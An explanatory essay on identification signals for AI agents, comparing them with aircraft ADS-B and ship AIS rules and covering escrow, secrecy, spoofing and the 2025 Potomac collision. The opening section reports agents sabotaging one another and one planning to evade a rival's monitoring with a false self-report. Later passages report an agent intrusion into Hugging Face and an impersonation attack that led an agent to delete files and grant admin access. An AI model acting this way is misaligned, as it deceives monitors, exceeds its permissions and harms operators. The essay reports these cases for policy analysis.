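# Mandatory identification signals for AI agents and the limits of operational secrecy

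## What identification signals do and when secrecy is legitimate

An identification signal is information that a vehicle or a piece of software sends so that others can tell what it is, whose it is, where it is or what it will do. Aircraft and ships have sent such signals by radio for decades. Several laws and technical standards would require something similar of AI agents, which are AI systems that browse websites, place orders and negotiate with limited human direction. Others can use a signal to avoid the sender, trust it or hold someone responsible for it. But rivals and attackers can also learn about the sender's plans, customers and defences from it, so any duty to identify oneself raises the question of who may withhold information, and from whom.

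An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) shows what can go wrong when agents don't know who they are dealing with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language. At the start, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours the agents ran into one another's changes, took them for deliberate obstruction and retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that hunted down competing processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's. One planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

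Nobody had given any of these agents a hostile instruction, but their orders conflicted and they could not see that. Many of the truces came after the agents recognised the conflict, explained themselves in notes and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, and 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. If the agents had declared themselves at the outset, each would have known that it faced a colleague with a different assignment and not a saboteur, though their orders would still have conflicted.

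*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, defines an agent as a system that repeatedly plans a step, acts with the tools it has and observes the outcome. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, and the *operator* is the person or company that runs the agent. A firm that runs its own purchasing agent is both. When a traveller uses a travel company's booking agent, the traveller is the principal and the company is the operator. There is often also a vendor, which hosts the language model the agent uses.

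### What a signal carries and who can read it

At minimum, an identification signal shows that its sender is an AI. This reveals little about the sender, but it lets a website or a person know what sort of exchange they are in. A fuller signal also identifies whose agent the sender is, so that the receiver knows where to direct a complaint. A signal can also include the sender's current state, which for an aircraft means position and speed and for a software agent might mean the permissions it holds. Finally, it can include what the sender is about to do. In Anthropic's experiment, the useful information was the other agents' tasks. Their names would have helped very little, since all three were copies of one model working for the same company.

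Designers can separate the kinds of information an identification signal carries. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal for identifiers that show whether an AI agent is involved and which one. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents declare their identity, the user they represent and their intent as separate items with each web request. In its example, the agent names its model but lists the user as "anonymous". But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found no documentation that 21 of them disclose by default even that they are AI.

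How the signal travels matters as much as what it contains. A sender can broadcast its identity to everyone in range, which has almost no substitute for avoiding collisions because nobody knows in advance who will be nearby. It can also show its identity to a counterparty on request, or place it in escrow, where only an authority can recover it under set conditions.

Identity escrow comes from cryptography. *Identity Escrow* (Kilian and Petrank, 1997) introduced a scheme in which party A gives party B information from which an authorised third party, E, could work out A's identity, without revealing that identity to B. B also receives a guarantee that E can do so. After the initial set-up, E is not involved until someone needs to know who A is.

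Escrow would have been useful in an incident in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous agent system had broken into its servers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described a log of more than 17,000 events and admitted that the company did not know which model had driven them. OpenAI revealed in a blog post on July 21 that its own models were involved, as Fortune (2026) reported. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, observe that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. The victim of such an attack can see the agent's actions and the vendor can see the account behind the model calls, but neither can link the two alone. Their remedy needs no standing signal. An authority plants distinctive content where the agent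 will read it, then asks the vendor to search its logs from a narrow period for that content. This works only for agents whose models run at a vendor that keeps such logs.

Escrow creates its own risk by gathering the secrets in one place. *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998) examined this risk when governments wanted access to encryption keys on similar terms. Proposals for agent IDs raise it again. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns that attackers could obtain a database linking agents to their users, and that an overreaching government could force a company to reveal the users of particular systems.

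### Four grounds for secrecy

Security is one legitimate reason for secrecy. Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion using its own AI agents on its own machines, which kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company. If those agents had told outside services who they belonged to and what they were looking for, the intruder might well have learned how much the defenders had found.

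Commercial confidentiality is the most familiar legitimate reason for secrecy in everyday dealings. In a test case from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), a benchmark of agents' loyalty to their principals, an agent is selling a used Honda with an asking price of $15,000. The owner would accept $12,000 but tells the agent not to reveal this. If the agent disclosed its full instructions to the buyer, the owner could lose up to $3,000.

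The military reason for secrecy is that an enemy can use a position report to aim. The same reason can apply to software, since an agent that orders fuel and spare parts for a unit may reveal where the unit is going. But failing to broadcast a position in shared space is also dangerous. The Army helicopter that collided with an airliner over Washington in January 2025 was not broadcasting its position by ADS-B, the system that airliners use.

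The last ground for secrecy is the principal's privacy. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who instructs an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals far more than a record of visits to airline websites would. Flanagan's larger worry is linkability, the degree to which an observer can tell that two actions came from the same sender. A signal can identify the software without identifying its user, but if the same identifier appears at the airline, the clinic and the recruiter, anyone who compares their records may be able to work out who the user is.

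Each of these grounds justifies withholding particular information from particular people. The car's owner has good reason to hide the price floor from the buyer, but not from a court. An air force can withhold a helicopter's position from the public and still give it to air traffic control. The traveller can browse fares anonymously but must give a name to board. The car's owner also told the agent not to mention that it was an AI. Commercial confidentiality does not justify that instruction, because disclosing that the agent is an AI does not reveal the price floor. The owner could reply that buyers will try tricks on software that they would not try on a person. That is a reasonable security argument, but it needs its own evidence. Secrecy is easiest to defend when the person claiming it can say what must stay hidden and from whom, and when the other side can protect itself without that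 information.

### Silence and false identification

As they stand, none of the four grounds justifies spoofing, which means sending a false signal. Going dark, or switching a signal off, deprives others of information but leaves them free to be careful. Spoofing exploits their trust, may shift blame to whoever's name the sender has used, and makes every honest signal slightly less credible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a false name gave an impostor more authority than having no name would have. The impostor took the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel the agent and owner already shared, the agent checked the underlying user number and refused. In a new channel, it accepted the name and complied with orders to delete files and hand over administrator access.

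Chan and colleagues distinguish two ways an attacker can use an ID to deceive a receiver. The attacker can forge an ID and attribute it to a trusted issuer, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. A digital signature on the ID lets the receiver detect a forgery. But a genuine ID still has a valid signature when it is attached to the wrong agent, so the receiver also needs proof that the ID belongs to that agent.

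Silence is harder to distinguish from falsehood on the web than at sea or in the air. A ship that stops transmitting is still visibly a ship, but an agent that sends no signal looks like a person to most websites, and people have long been able to assume they are dealing with a person. Six of the 30 agents in the *AI Agent Index* present themselves to websites with the software label of an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from residential or local addresses. If the agent is in fact driving a Chrome browser, the label is accurate about the software but misleading about who is operating it. Whether that counts as silence or false identification depends on what the label has come to mean to the people who read it, and a law would have to settle this explicitly.

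### A simple cost model

Whether a sender should broadcast depends on how much harm the signal prevents and how much it exposes. Let p be the chance that an encounter turns out harmful without the signal, and q the chance with it. L is the total loss from a harmful encounter, whoever bears it. On the other side, a is the chance that an adversary exploits the signal, and S is what the sender loses if that happens. Broadcasting is worth it overall when

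(p − q)L > aS

As an invented example, let p = 0.002, q = 0.0004, L = 1,000,000, a = 0.3 and S = 4,000, with the losses in dollars. The signal lowers the chance of harm by 0.0016, which is worth $1,600, and the exposure costs 0.3 × 4,000, or $1,200. Broadcasting therefore leaves everyone together $400 better off per encounter.

If the sender bears only half of L, it gains $800 from signalling but faces $1,200 of exposure, so it stays silent. The argument for a mandate is that too much of the benefit goes to others for the sender to signal voluntarily. An alternative is to make the signal readable only by the parties who need it. If this cuts a to 0.05, the exposure costs $200 and the sender discloses willingly.

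| Per encounter, invented figures | Open broadcast (a = 0.3) | Restricted reading (a = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided, all parties | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Harm avoided, sender's half | $800 | $800 |
| Sender's expected loss from exposure | $1,200 | $200 |
| Net result for the sender | −$400 | +$600 |
| Net result for all parties | +$400 | +$1,400 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the sender broadcasts voluntarily when a is below 0.2, and broadcasting does more harm than good when a is above 0.4, so a mandate helps only between those values. The upper limit falls quickly as the stakes for the sender rise. If S were $40,000, as it might be for a warship or a bank's defences, broadcasting would do more harm than good once a passed 0.04. The right-hand column assumes that restricting who can read the signal does not change q, which holds if the party about to be harmed can still read it.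 Under escrow that party usually cannot, and an authority learns the name only afterwards, so the chance of harm falls only to the extent that the prospect of being traced makes operators more careful.

The model leaves out a good deal, and some of the omissions make disclosure look more harmful than it is. It counts S as a loss to everyone, but if the buyer of the Honda learns the price floor, the seller's $3,000 goes to the buyer. It also assumes that an agent that discloses nothing is safe. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (Rani, 2026) shows that an adversary can infer such an agent's private limits from the pace of its concessions and the timing of its offers. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, a negotiating policy with deliberate randomness cut the accuracy of these guesses by 43 to 50%, but some leakage remained. The value of a should therefore include only the *additional*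 risk that the signal brings.

False signals reduce the benefit of open broadcasting. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that an encounter with a falsely identified agent has a 0.02 chance of being harmful, ten times the chance with a silent agent, because the receiver is less cautious. Then the $400 surplus from open broadcasting would disappear if about one signal in fifty were false.

The value of p also changes as habits change. Once most senders signal, receivers stop checking by other means, and the few who remain silent, including those with a lawful exemption, become more dangerous to meet than before. AI agents already rely on labels in this way. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) cites experiments in which displayed identity changed how agents weighed information, and others in which forged profiles changed which other agent an agent chose to use. People may do the same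 after an incident. Chan and colleagues warn that investigators who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, who may lack the money or expertise to show that the ID system was at fault.

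## Aircraft: ADS-B, the military exception and the privacy of flights

Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) is a system that aircraft use to broadcast their identity and position by radio. It is automatic because the pilot does nothing to send the signal, and dependent because it relies on the aircraft's own navigation equipment. Unlike radar, which measures an aircraft's position, ADS-B transmits what the aircraft reports about itself. Nearly every argument about ADS-B concerns the fact that anyone in range can receive the signal.

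### What the signal carries

Aircraft broadcast their position through ADS-B Out, the transmitting half of the ADS-B system. A satellite navigation receiver on board works out the position, which is transmitted once a second with the aircraft's altitude, velocity and identification, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019). Ground stations pass the data to air traffic controllers, who in most cases get a more accurate position than radar gives them. Other aircraft can pick up the signal directly, and so can anyone on the ground with a cheap receiver. Tracking websites combine data from many such receivers to show each aircraft's path in real time.

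Each message includes a 24-bit address that belongs to the airframe and normally stays the same for years. The aircraft also sends a call sign, which for an airliner is based on the flight number. In the United States a public register links the address to the tail number and the owner, so anyone who has looked up an address once can recognise that aircraft on every later flight.

The ADS-B message is unencrypted because any two aircraft, from any country, must be able to read each other's positions immediately. If it were encrypted, every cockpit and control centre in the world would need the key, and a key shared that widely would soon leak. Air forces do encrypt the identification signals they exchange among themselves, because they can control who holds the keys.

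A digital signature would prove who sent an ADS-B message without hiding its contents. The main obstacle is that the messages are too short to hold one. ADS-B uses an older transponder format whose messages have 112 bits, only 56 of which carry the contents. A modern signature takes about 512 bits, and sending it would add traffic to a frequency that is already crowded. Some authority would also have to issue, replace and cancel keys for aircraft across every border. The format's 24 check bits only catch garbled messages. Anyone can compute them, so a forger with a suitable radio can produce a message that passes the check. Controllers can detect an invented aircraft by comparing the broadcast with radar, which would show nothing at the reported position.

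ADS-B In receives the signals that other aircraft broadcast. It shows nearby traffic on a cockpit display and can give a spoken alert with another aircraft's direction, height and distance. It doesn't reveal the aircraft's own position, because it only receives. US rules require many aircraft to transmit but don't require any to receive, although the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates accidents, has recommended such a requirement since 2008, as CBS News reports in *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). As a result, aircraft owners have paid to broadcast their positions, but much of that information never reaches another cockpit.

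### The duty to transmit and the 2019 exception

Since January 1, 2020, section 91.225 of the US federal aviation regulations has required aircraft to have working ADS-B Out above 10,000 feet and in the controlled airspace around busy airports. The same section, reproduced in *FAR DECODED* by the training company Angle of Attack, also requires anyone operating an aircraft with ADS-B Out to keep it transmitting "at all times" unless an exception applies. An owner who installs the equipment to visit a big airport must therefore also transmit over empty countryside. The regulation forbids most drones from transmitting because they could crowd the frequency.

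The Department of Defense objected as soon as the FAA proposed the system in 2007. The final rule, issued in 2010, still had no national security exception. The FAA thought it unworkable to vary the requirements with the nature of the flight, but promised to work with the military on its concerns. As private websites got better at tracking flights, the police, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces complained that anyone could watch their aircraft. Under a 2018 agreement with the Pentagon, the FAA exempted certain military aircraft from transmitting, and Congress wrote the exemption into the defence act for fiscal 2019, according to Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026).

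In July 2019 the FAA added a general exception to the transmission requirement for "sensitive government missions". It covers federal, state and local bodies engaged in national defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement, if transmitting would compromise the mission or endanger people. The FAA's examples include combat air patrols, counter-drug work, border surveillance and the transport of important officials. The FAA put the rule into force before inviting comments, arguing that months of public discussion would publicise the weakness it wanted to fix.

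Under the exception, each agency decides which of its missions are sensitive, and the FAA checks only that air traffic control can safely handle aircraft that are not transmitting. The FAA approves broad types of mission rather than individual flights because an urgent operation cannot wait for paperwork. That is a sensible reason, but it means that nobody outside the agency asks whether a particular flight needs to stop transmitting. The FAA wrote that it did not expect agencies to use the exception routinely, but it set no limit on its use.

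AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that only about 20% of Black Hawk flights had ADS-B Out switched on in the Army battalion whose helicopter later crashed near Washington. The investigation would show that some of the other flights lacked the signal unintentionally, but flying without it had become normal.

### The collision of January 29, 2025

An Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River at 8:48 on a clear evening, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three on the helicopter died. The NTSB's chairwoman presented the findings to Congress a year later. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes in unusual detail the effects of a missing signal and their limits.

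The helicopter was on a training flight for a pilot's annual evaluation with night-vision goggles. The crew was also rehearsing the evacuation of senior officials after an attack on the capital, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in AVweb's *Black Hawk ADS-B Was Off Because Mission Profile Was Classified*. The Pentagon considered the route and landing sites sensitive, so the crew had permission not to broadcast ADS-B.

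The helicopter crew seem to have tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, as the helicopter turned towards the busy airspace, someone on board switched the transponder to Mode S, the setting that should have started ADS-B Out. Investigators think the crew did this so that controllers and other aircraft could see them. Army procedure barred crews from changing transponder modes in flight. An Army commander defended the ban by citing the time a pilot would spend looking down at the controls, but according to the helicopter's manual, the change took two button presses.

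The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B. The transponder's ADS-B function was off and its time source was wrong, and there was no record of the helicopter broadcasting since the Army installed the unit in April 2023. A faulty solder joint also made the transponder answer radar with the wrong aircraft address, although no other aircraft nearby was using that address. Seven more of the battalion's helicopters had no recent history of transmitting, according to slides from the NTSB's board meeting (NTSB, 2026), and the Army hadn't known about any of the eight. The exception had probably helped to hide the fault, because a helicopter that never transmits does not stand out when four flights in five don't transmit.

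News reports have often simplified why the Army aircraft was not broadcasting ADS-B. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (Funk, 2026), an Associated Press story, attributed the missing broadcast to security concerns, while AVweb reported that the crew had turned ADS-B off. The Army's own investigation, published in October 2026, gave two explanations: the equipment had failed, and the crew was also authorised to fly without it.

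The NTSB concluded in its 55th finding that the helicopter's lack of ADS-B Out did not contribute to the accident. The helicopter's transponder was still replying to radar, so the controller had its position and speed, and a broadcast would not have noticeably changed when his conflict alert sounded. The jet had no ADS-B In, so its pilots would not have received a broadcast. In the earlier cost model, p − q was therefore close to zero that night.

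With a receiver in the jet, the answer changes. The NTSB's simulations and the flight recordings give this sequence:

| Before the collision | Event | Real or simulated |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | Controller tells the helicopter about the jet | Real; the word "circling" was lost in poor reception |
| 59 seconds | ADS-B In gives the jet's crew a first spoken alert | Simulated |
| 48 seconds | Tablets on the helicopter show an alert about the jet | Simulated; the pilots were probably not looking at them |
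| 35 seconds | ADS-B In gives the jet's crew a second alert | Simulated |
| About 20 seconds | The jet's existing collision-avoidance system announces "Traffic, traffic" | Real |
| 1 second | The jet's crew reacts | Real |

The existing system did not show the direction of the traffic, and its designers had blocked instructions to climb or descend when the aircraft was below 900 feet, to avoid false alarms near runways. The two pilots who received its warning were busy and had been trained not to manoeuvre on that warning alone. According to FLYING Magazine's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision*, the report suggests that a working ADS-B Out on the helicopter, together with ADS-B In on the jet, would have given the crews more time. That fits the finding that the missing broadcast made no difference by itself.

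The jet was broadcasting its position, and the helicopter's pilots carried tablets that could show it. But they were flying low in night-vision goggles, the tablets were probably strapped to their thighs, and the tablets' alerts did not play through their helmets. This is why the NTSB asked for a display with alerts the crew can hear, not just a receiver.

The board instead gave the probable cause as the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots seeing and avoiding one another. At the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the river's eastern bank would pass about 75 feet below a jet approaching the runway in use. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, up to 12 aircraft at once. The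 helicopter crew did not receive his last instruction, to pass behind the jet, because someone aboard pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds while he was speaking.

Between January 2018 and February 2025, radar data showed 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet between airplanes and helicopters on the two routes the Black Hawk used, 348 of them within 500 feet. The FAA had the data but did not use it to track the risk. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) lists 74 findings and 50 recommendations, most of them about routes, controllers and safety management, so a signalling rule can fix only a small part of the problem.

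### From the ROTOR Act to the December agreement

Congress still focused on the signal. The Senate's ROTOR Act would require ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already have ADS-B Out. It would also override the 2018 agreement, repeal the exemption in the defence act and let the FAA grant exceptions only for sensitive government missions. In February 2026 the bill fell one vote short in the House, 264 to 133, under a procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. In April the House passed its own ALERT Act by 396 to 10. That bill left the FAA to set the standards for ADS-B and gave military aircraft more room to fly without broadcasting for operational security.

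The case for a military exception is that anyone can receive the signal, so an adversary could use it to stop a mission or endanger the crew. Training flights are harder to judge, because broadcasting a practice evacuation on the real route may give away the plan. The counterargument is that the helicopter was practising beneath an approach path used by passenger aircraft, whose passengers had no part in the secret and no say in the risk. A force can sometimes rehearse at a quieter hour or on a different route, but passengers can't avoid an aircraft they don't know is there.

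Supporters of the Senate bill could also point to the armed forces' conduct. Ryan reports in *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision* that after the crash, the FAA and the Pentagon agreed that military aircraft in the Washington region would broadcast. The Army's investigator, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, recommended ADS-B Out around Washington and generally in the airspace of the busiest airports, and off-the-shelf ADS-B In receivers for flights over dense cities. Neither recommendation went as far as the Senate bill, and his report does not represent the Pentagon's position. But the report makes it harder to argue that broadcasting near a large airport is incompatible with Army operations. ADS-B In raises no secrecy concern because it only receives signals, so the only objections are cost and installation.

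Senator Ted Cruz, who led the negotiations for Senate Republicans, claimed after the Army report that 67 lives "would have been saved" with both halves of the system in place. The NTSB said more cautiously that the extra information could have enabled the jet's crew to act earlier.

In November the House and Senate transport committees agreed on the civilian rules, including ADS-B In for aircraft that must broadcast, but not on the military provisions. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reported that the airline pilots' union wanted military aircraft to both send and receive, under rules that the FAA would set and oversee, so the dispute was partly about who would make the rules for military aircraft. Senator Jerry Moran, who chairs the Senate's aviation subcommittee, said he would not be surprised if Congress failed to finish that year, according to Daleo (2026),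 in *Congress' ADS-B Mandate May Not Happen This Year, Senator Says*. By then 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open.

The four committees reached a final agreement on December 7, 2026. *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members, reports that the agreement keeps the sensitive-mission exception but narrows it. Routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying "other federal officials" no longer qualify, though that last phrase seems to keep the exception for the most senior officials. The FAA has one year to revise its regulations and agreements to match, and must then review and update the exceptions every year.

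The text also adds outside checks, whereas in 2019 the FAA said only that it hoped flying without the signal would not become routine. It requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to compare how often agencies used the exception before and after the change. It also requires the transport department's inspector general to audit the FAA's oversight, and every agency that uses the exception to undergo a yearly compliance review.

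Both chambers still have to pass the agreed text, and the president has to sign it, before it becomes law. If Congress does not act before its term ends in early January, the bill has to start again.

The new wording would apparently have required the Black Hawk to broadcast, since its crew was on a proficiency flight, but it would not have fixed the transponder. To catch such faults, the NTSB recommended that the armed forces check at least once a year that each transponder is transmitting with the right settings and address. The Army told reporters that it was inspecting all 3,585 of its helicopters. A duty to signal needs this kind of routine testing, because a sender whose equipment has failed may believe that it is complying.

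### Hiding a private flight

Most flights have no mission to protect. Airlines have shared their flight data since the late 1990s, and each of their passengers is hidden among hundreds of others. But tracking a business jet with one owner largely means tracking that owner and a few colleagues.

The FAA offers owners two main forms of protection. Under the older one, the Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed programme, an owner can ask the FAA to leave an aircraft out of the data feed it gives to tracking companies, or to share its data on condition that the companies do not show it to the public. This works against websites that depend on the FAA's feed, but not against volunteer networks that pick up the broadcasts with their own antennas, because the volunteers never signed the FAA's terms.

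The newer protection changes the signal itself. The FAA's *Equip ADS-B* page directs owners to the Privacy ICAO Address programme, named after the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose member states assign the permanent addresses. The FAA gives the aircraft a temporary address that is not in the public register, and the owner uses a call sign from a third party. Controllers and nearby pilots still see the aircraft's complete and accurate position. The FAA keeps a record of which aircraft has each temporary address, so the programme is a working example of a pseudonym with identity escrow. It applies only in US airspace, so an aircraft going abroad must switch back to its permanent address.

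A temporary address protects an aircraft's identity better when more similar aircraft nearby change theirs at the same time. If ten similar jets at one airport all changed their addresses on the same night, an observer trying to follow one of them would have a one in ten chance of picking the right new address. If a small airfield has only one large jet, the observer can link the new address to the old one because it appears in the same place and on the same kind of aircraft. Someone at the fence can also photograph the tail number while a receiver logs the address. Jack Sweeney, a student who published the movements of Elon Musk's jet, kept doing so after the jet began using temporary addresses.

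Frequent address changes would make tracking harder, but owners have to request each new address and can do so only at intervals. Small aircraft that use the second American ADS-B frequency can generate a temporary address themselves under Section 91.227, provided the pilot has not filed a flight plan or requested air traffic services. Pilots who want a controller's help have to identify themselves. Very few business jets can use temporary addresses this way, since they nearly always fly on a flight plan.

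Since 2025 private owners have also been able to ask the FAA to withhold their names and addresses from the public register. That will help with new aircraft, but people already have copies of the register entries for older ones.

### What flight records reveal

Strohmeier and colleagues (2018), in *The Real First Class?*, tested how much an outsider could learn from these broadcasts by combining public information about aircraft ownership with unfiltered signals from a worldwide network of volunteer receivers. To study governments, they followed 542 aircraft belonging to 113 states over 18 months and looked for occasions when several governments' aircraft were at the same place at about the same time. This identified 47 publicly known meetings and 18 that had not been made public.

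They then studied 36 companies listed on American and European stock markets and identified seven mergers or acquisitions. In all seven, the buyer's aircraft had visited the target before the announcement, on average 61 days earlier. A trader who knew what such a visit meant would have had about two months, on average, to buy the target's shares.

The second result is less alarming than it looks, because seven out of seven shows that buyers fly to their targets but not how many similar trips lead to nothing. If a company's jet makes 50 trips a year to towns where other firms have their headquarters, and one of them precedes a takeover, someone who bets on every trip will be wrong 49 times. The flight record becomes dangerous when an observer already has a reason to look. In April 2019 the oil company Occidental was fighting to buy a rival and needed money. Analysts noticed that an Occidental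 jet had flown to Omaha, the home of Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, and within days Berkshire had promised Occidental $10 billion.

Strohmeier and colleagues also examined five protections then available to aircraft owners. Many owners were using them, but none was effective against this kind of analysis. The study predates the FAA's temporary addresses and so did not test them, but it was mainly the pattern of places and times that revealed the flights, not the address. A company that wants to hide a negotiation does better to charter an aircraft that other customers also use, because its flights are then mixed with theirs.

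Military aircraft can also be tracked without ADS-B. If a helicopter stops broadcasting its position but still answers radar, a network of receivers can calculate its location from the slightly different times at which its replies arrive. Satellites can similarly detect ships that have switched off their transponders. Turning off ADS-B alone therefore hides an aircraft more reliably from casual observers than from determined ones, which reduces the security benefit of the military exception without reducing the safety risk.

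### Landing fees and other second uses

Most aircraft owners worry more about being billed using ADS-B data than about being spied on. Airports charge landing fees, but a busy small airport may not have staff to write down tail numbers. ADS-B data shows which aircraft landed and when, so some airports began using it to identify whom to charge. Pilots felt cheated, and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that when the government made the equipment compulsory, it had promised to use the data only for safety and the efficient use of airspace.

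In June 2026, Louisiana banned anyone from using ADS-B data to calculate or collect fees and taxes from aircraft under 12,500 pounds on private flights (Ryan, 2026, *Louisiana Governor Signs Ban on ADS-B Billing*). Violators can be fined up to $500. The state senate passed the law unanimously and the lower house by 91 to 8. Airports may still charge for landings, but they need another way to find out who landed, such as a camera. Florida and Montana also restrict the practice. Louisiana's airport managers opposed the ban, though they said they knew of no airport in the state that used the data to charge noncommercial private pilots. If they are right, the practice had hardly begun there, and complying with the ban should cost little.

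Section 105 of the ALERT Act would apply the idea nationally. According to *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026), it would stop public and private bodies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from aircraft owners without their consent. It would also generally stop officials from opening a civil investigation based only on that data. The Senate's bill had no such provision. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told senators in May that ADS-B was never meant to be a tool for collecting fees, and that his agency discouraged airports from using it as one.

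Airports argue that the landing fees are already due. In *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill*, Ryan (2026) reports testimony from Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives, that ADS-B data helps airports collect money for safety projects. Hauptli added that some pilots had threatened to switch off ADS-B to avoid paying, which would be bad for safety.

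That last point better supports the other side. Take an invented example in which one broadcast near a quiet airfield lowers the chance of a fatal collision by one in ten million. If the pilot values life and aircraft at $10 million, the broadcast is worth $1 to the pilot, less than a $25 landing fee. The fee is only a transfer, like the $3,000 in the Honda sale, but if the pilot switches off the broadcast to avoid it, other people lose the protection of the signal. Switching off is illegal for a pilot whose aircraft has the equipment, and Hauptli gave no count of pilots who had done it. The fee is more likely to affect owners who fly only where ADS-B is optional, because they can decide not to install it.

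Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a campaign group, calls Section 105 a tax break for the rich at the expense of people who will never board a private aircraft, and warns that states and cities would find it harder to collect aircraft taxes. The Congressional Budget Office expected the lost revenue to be small. In a poll of 1,000 likely voters commissioned by the group, 36% supported the provision when it was first described, 25% opposed it and 39% were unsure. After hearing arguments for and against, 28% supported it and 49% opposed it. A shift that large mostly shows that few people had a view beforehand, and the group had an interest in the result. Its complaint about fairness applies less to Louisiana's limit, because the weight threshold there leaves out the large business jets the group has in mind.

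The ban on investigations deserves more attention than it has had. Landing fees are small, and airports can collect them in other ways. But when an aircraft repeatedly flies too low over a town, the broadcast record may be the only evidence of who was flying it. If officials could not open a civil case on that record alone, they would first need a witness who had read the tail number. A narrower law could bar the use of ADS-B for billing but let officials investigate dangerous flying with it, a use much closer to the safety purpose that pilots say the government promised them.

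## Ships: AIS, false positions and switched-off transponders

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and movement by radio. As with ADS-B, each sender reports its own data, and anyone in range can receive it. But at sea, a captain is allowed to switch the signal off when sending it would endanger the ship. Many captains also switch it off for less legitimate reasons, and some ships send false data. Satellites can now detect ships that aren't transmitting, so researchers can measure how common they are.

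### What AIS sends

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, sets out the signal's contents in its *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024).

| Data | Examples | Where they come from | How often the ship sends them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | IMO number, name, call sign, dimensions, type of ship | The installer programs them | Every 6 minutes |
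| Dynamic | Position, time, course, speed, heading | The ship's sensors | Every 2 to 12 seconds under way, every 3 minutes at anchor |
| Voyage | Draught, hazardous cargo, destination, arrival time | Mostly typed in by the crew | Every 6 minutes |

Each message also carries a nine-digit radio identity number, the MMSI, whose first three digits normally show the country where the ship is registered. Other ships can usually receive the signal within a few tens of nautical miles. Satellites pick it up in mid-ocean, and tracking companies sell the combined record to any buyer, including traders, insurers and journalists.

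The hand-typed fields are unreliable even when nobody means to deceive. IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal from European governments and shipping bodies, examined 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam. Only 37% of the ships gave the port's standard code as their destination, and the others used more than 30 different versions. Receivers can trust the destination field least, although it is the closest thing AIS has to an intent declaration, a signal that states what the sender is about to do.

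### Who must transmit, and who may stop

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires AIS on ships of 300 gross tonnage or more on international voyages, cargo ships of 500 or more on domestic voyages, and passenger ships of any size. IMO's *Amendments to Chapters IV and V, and the Appendix* (2026), due to take effect in January 2028, keep those thresholds but let a ship carry a newer radio system, VDES, instead of AIS. They also keep a yearly test of the identity data and the radio. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB asked the American armed forces to do a similar check on aircraft transponders.

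Warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt from the AIS requirement. SOLAS encourages them to comply as far as is reasonable, but their own governments decide what is reasonable. Governments also decide how far the requirement applies to fishing vessels. The European Union requires AIS on its fishing vessels of 15 metres or longer, while many countries in Asia and Africa require it on far fewer boats.

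SOLAS requires a ship with AIS to keep it running "at all times", except where international rules protect navigational information. It also requires ships to take the IMO's operating guidelines into account. Under the 2015 version, Resolution A.1106(29), a master may switch AIS off if they believe that transmitting might compromise the ship's safety or security. The master should log the action and the reason, and switch AIS on again once the danger has passed. In an area with compulsory ship reporting, the master should also tell the authority, unless doing so would increase the danger.

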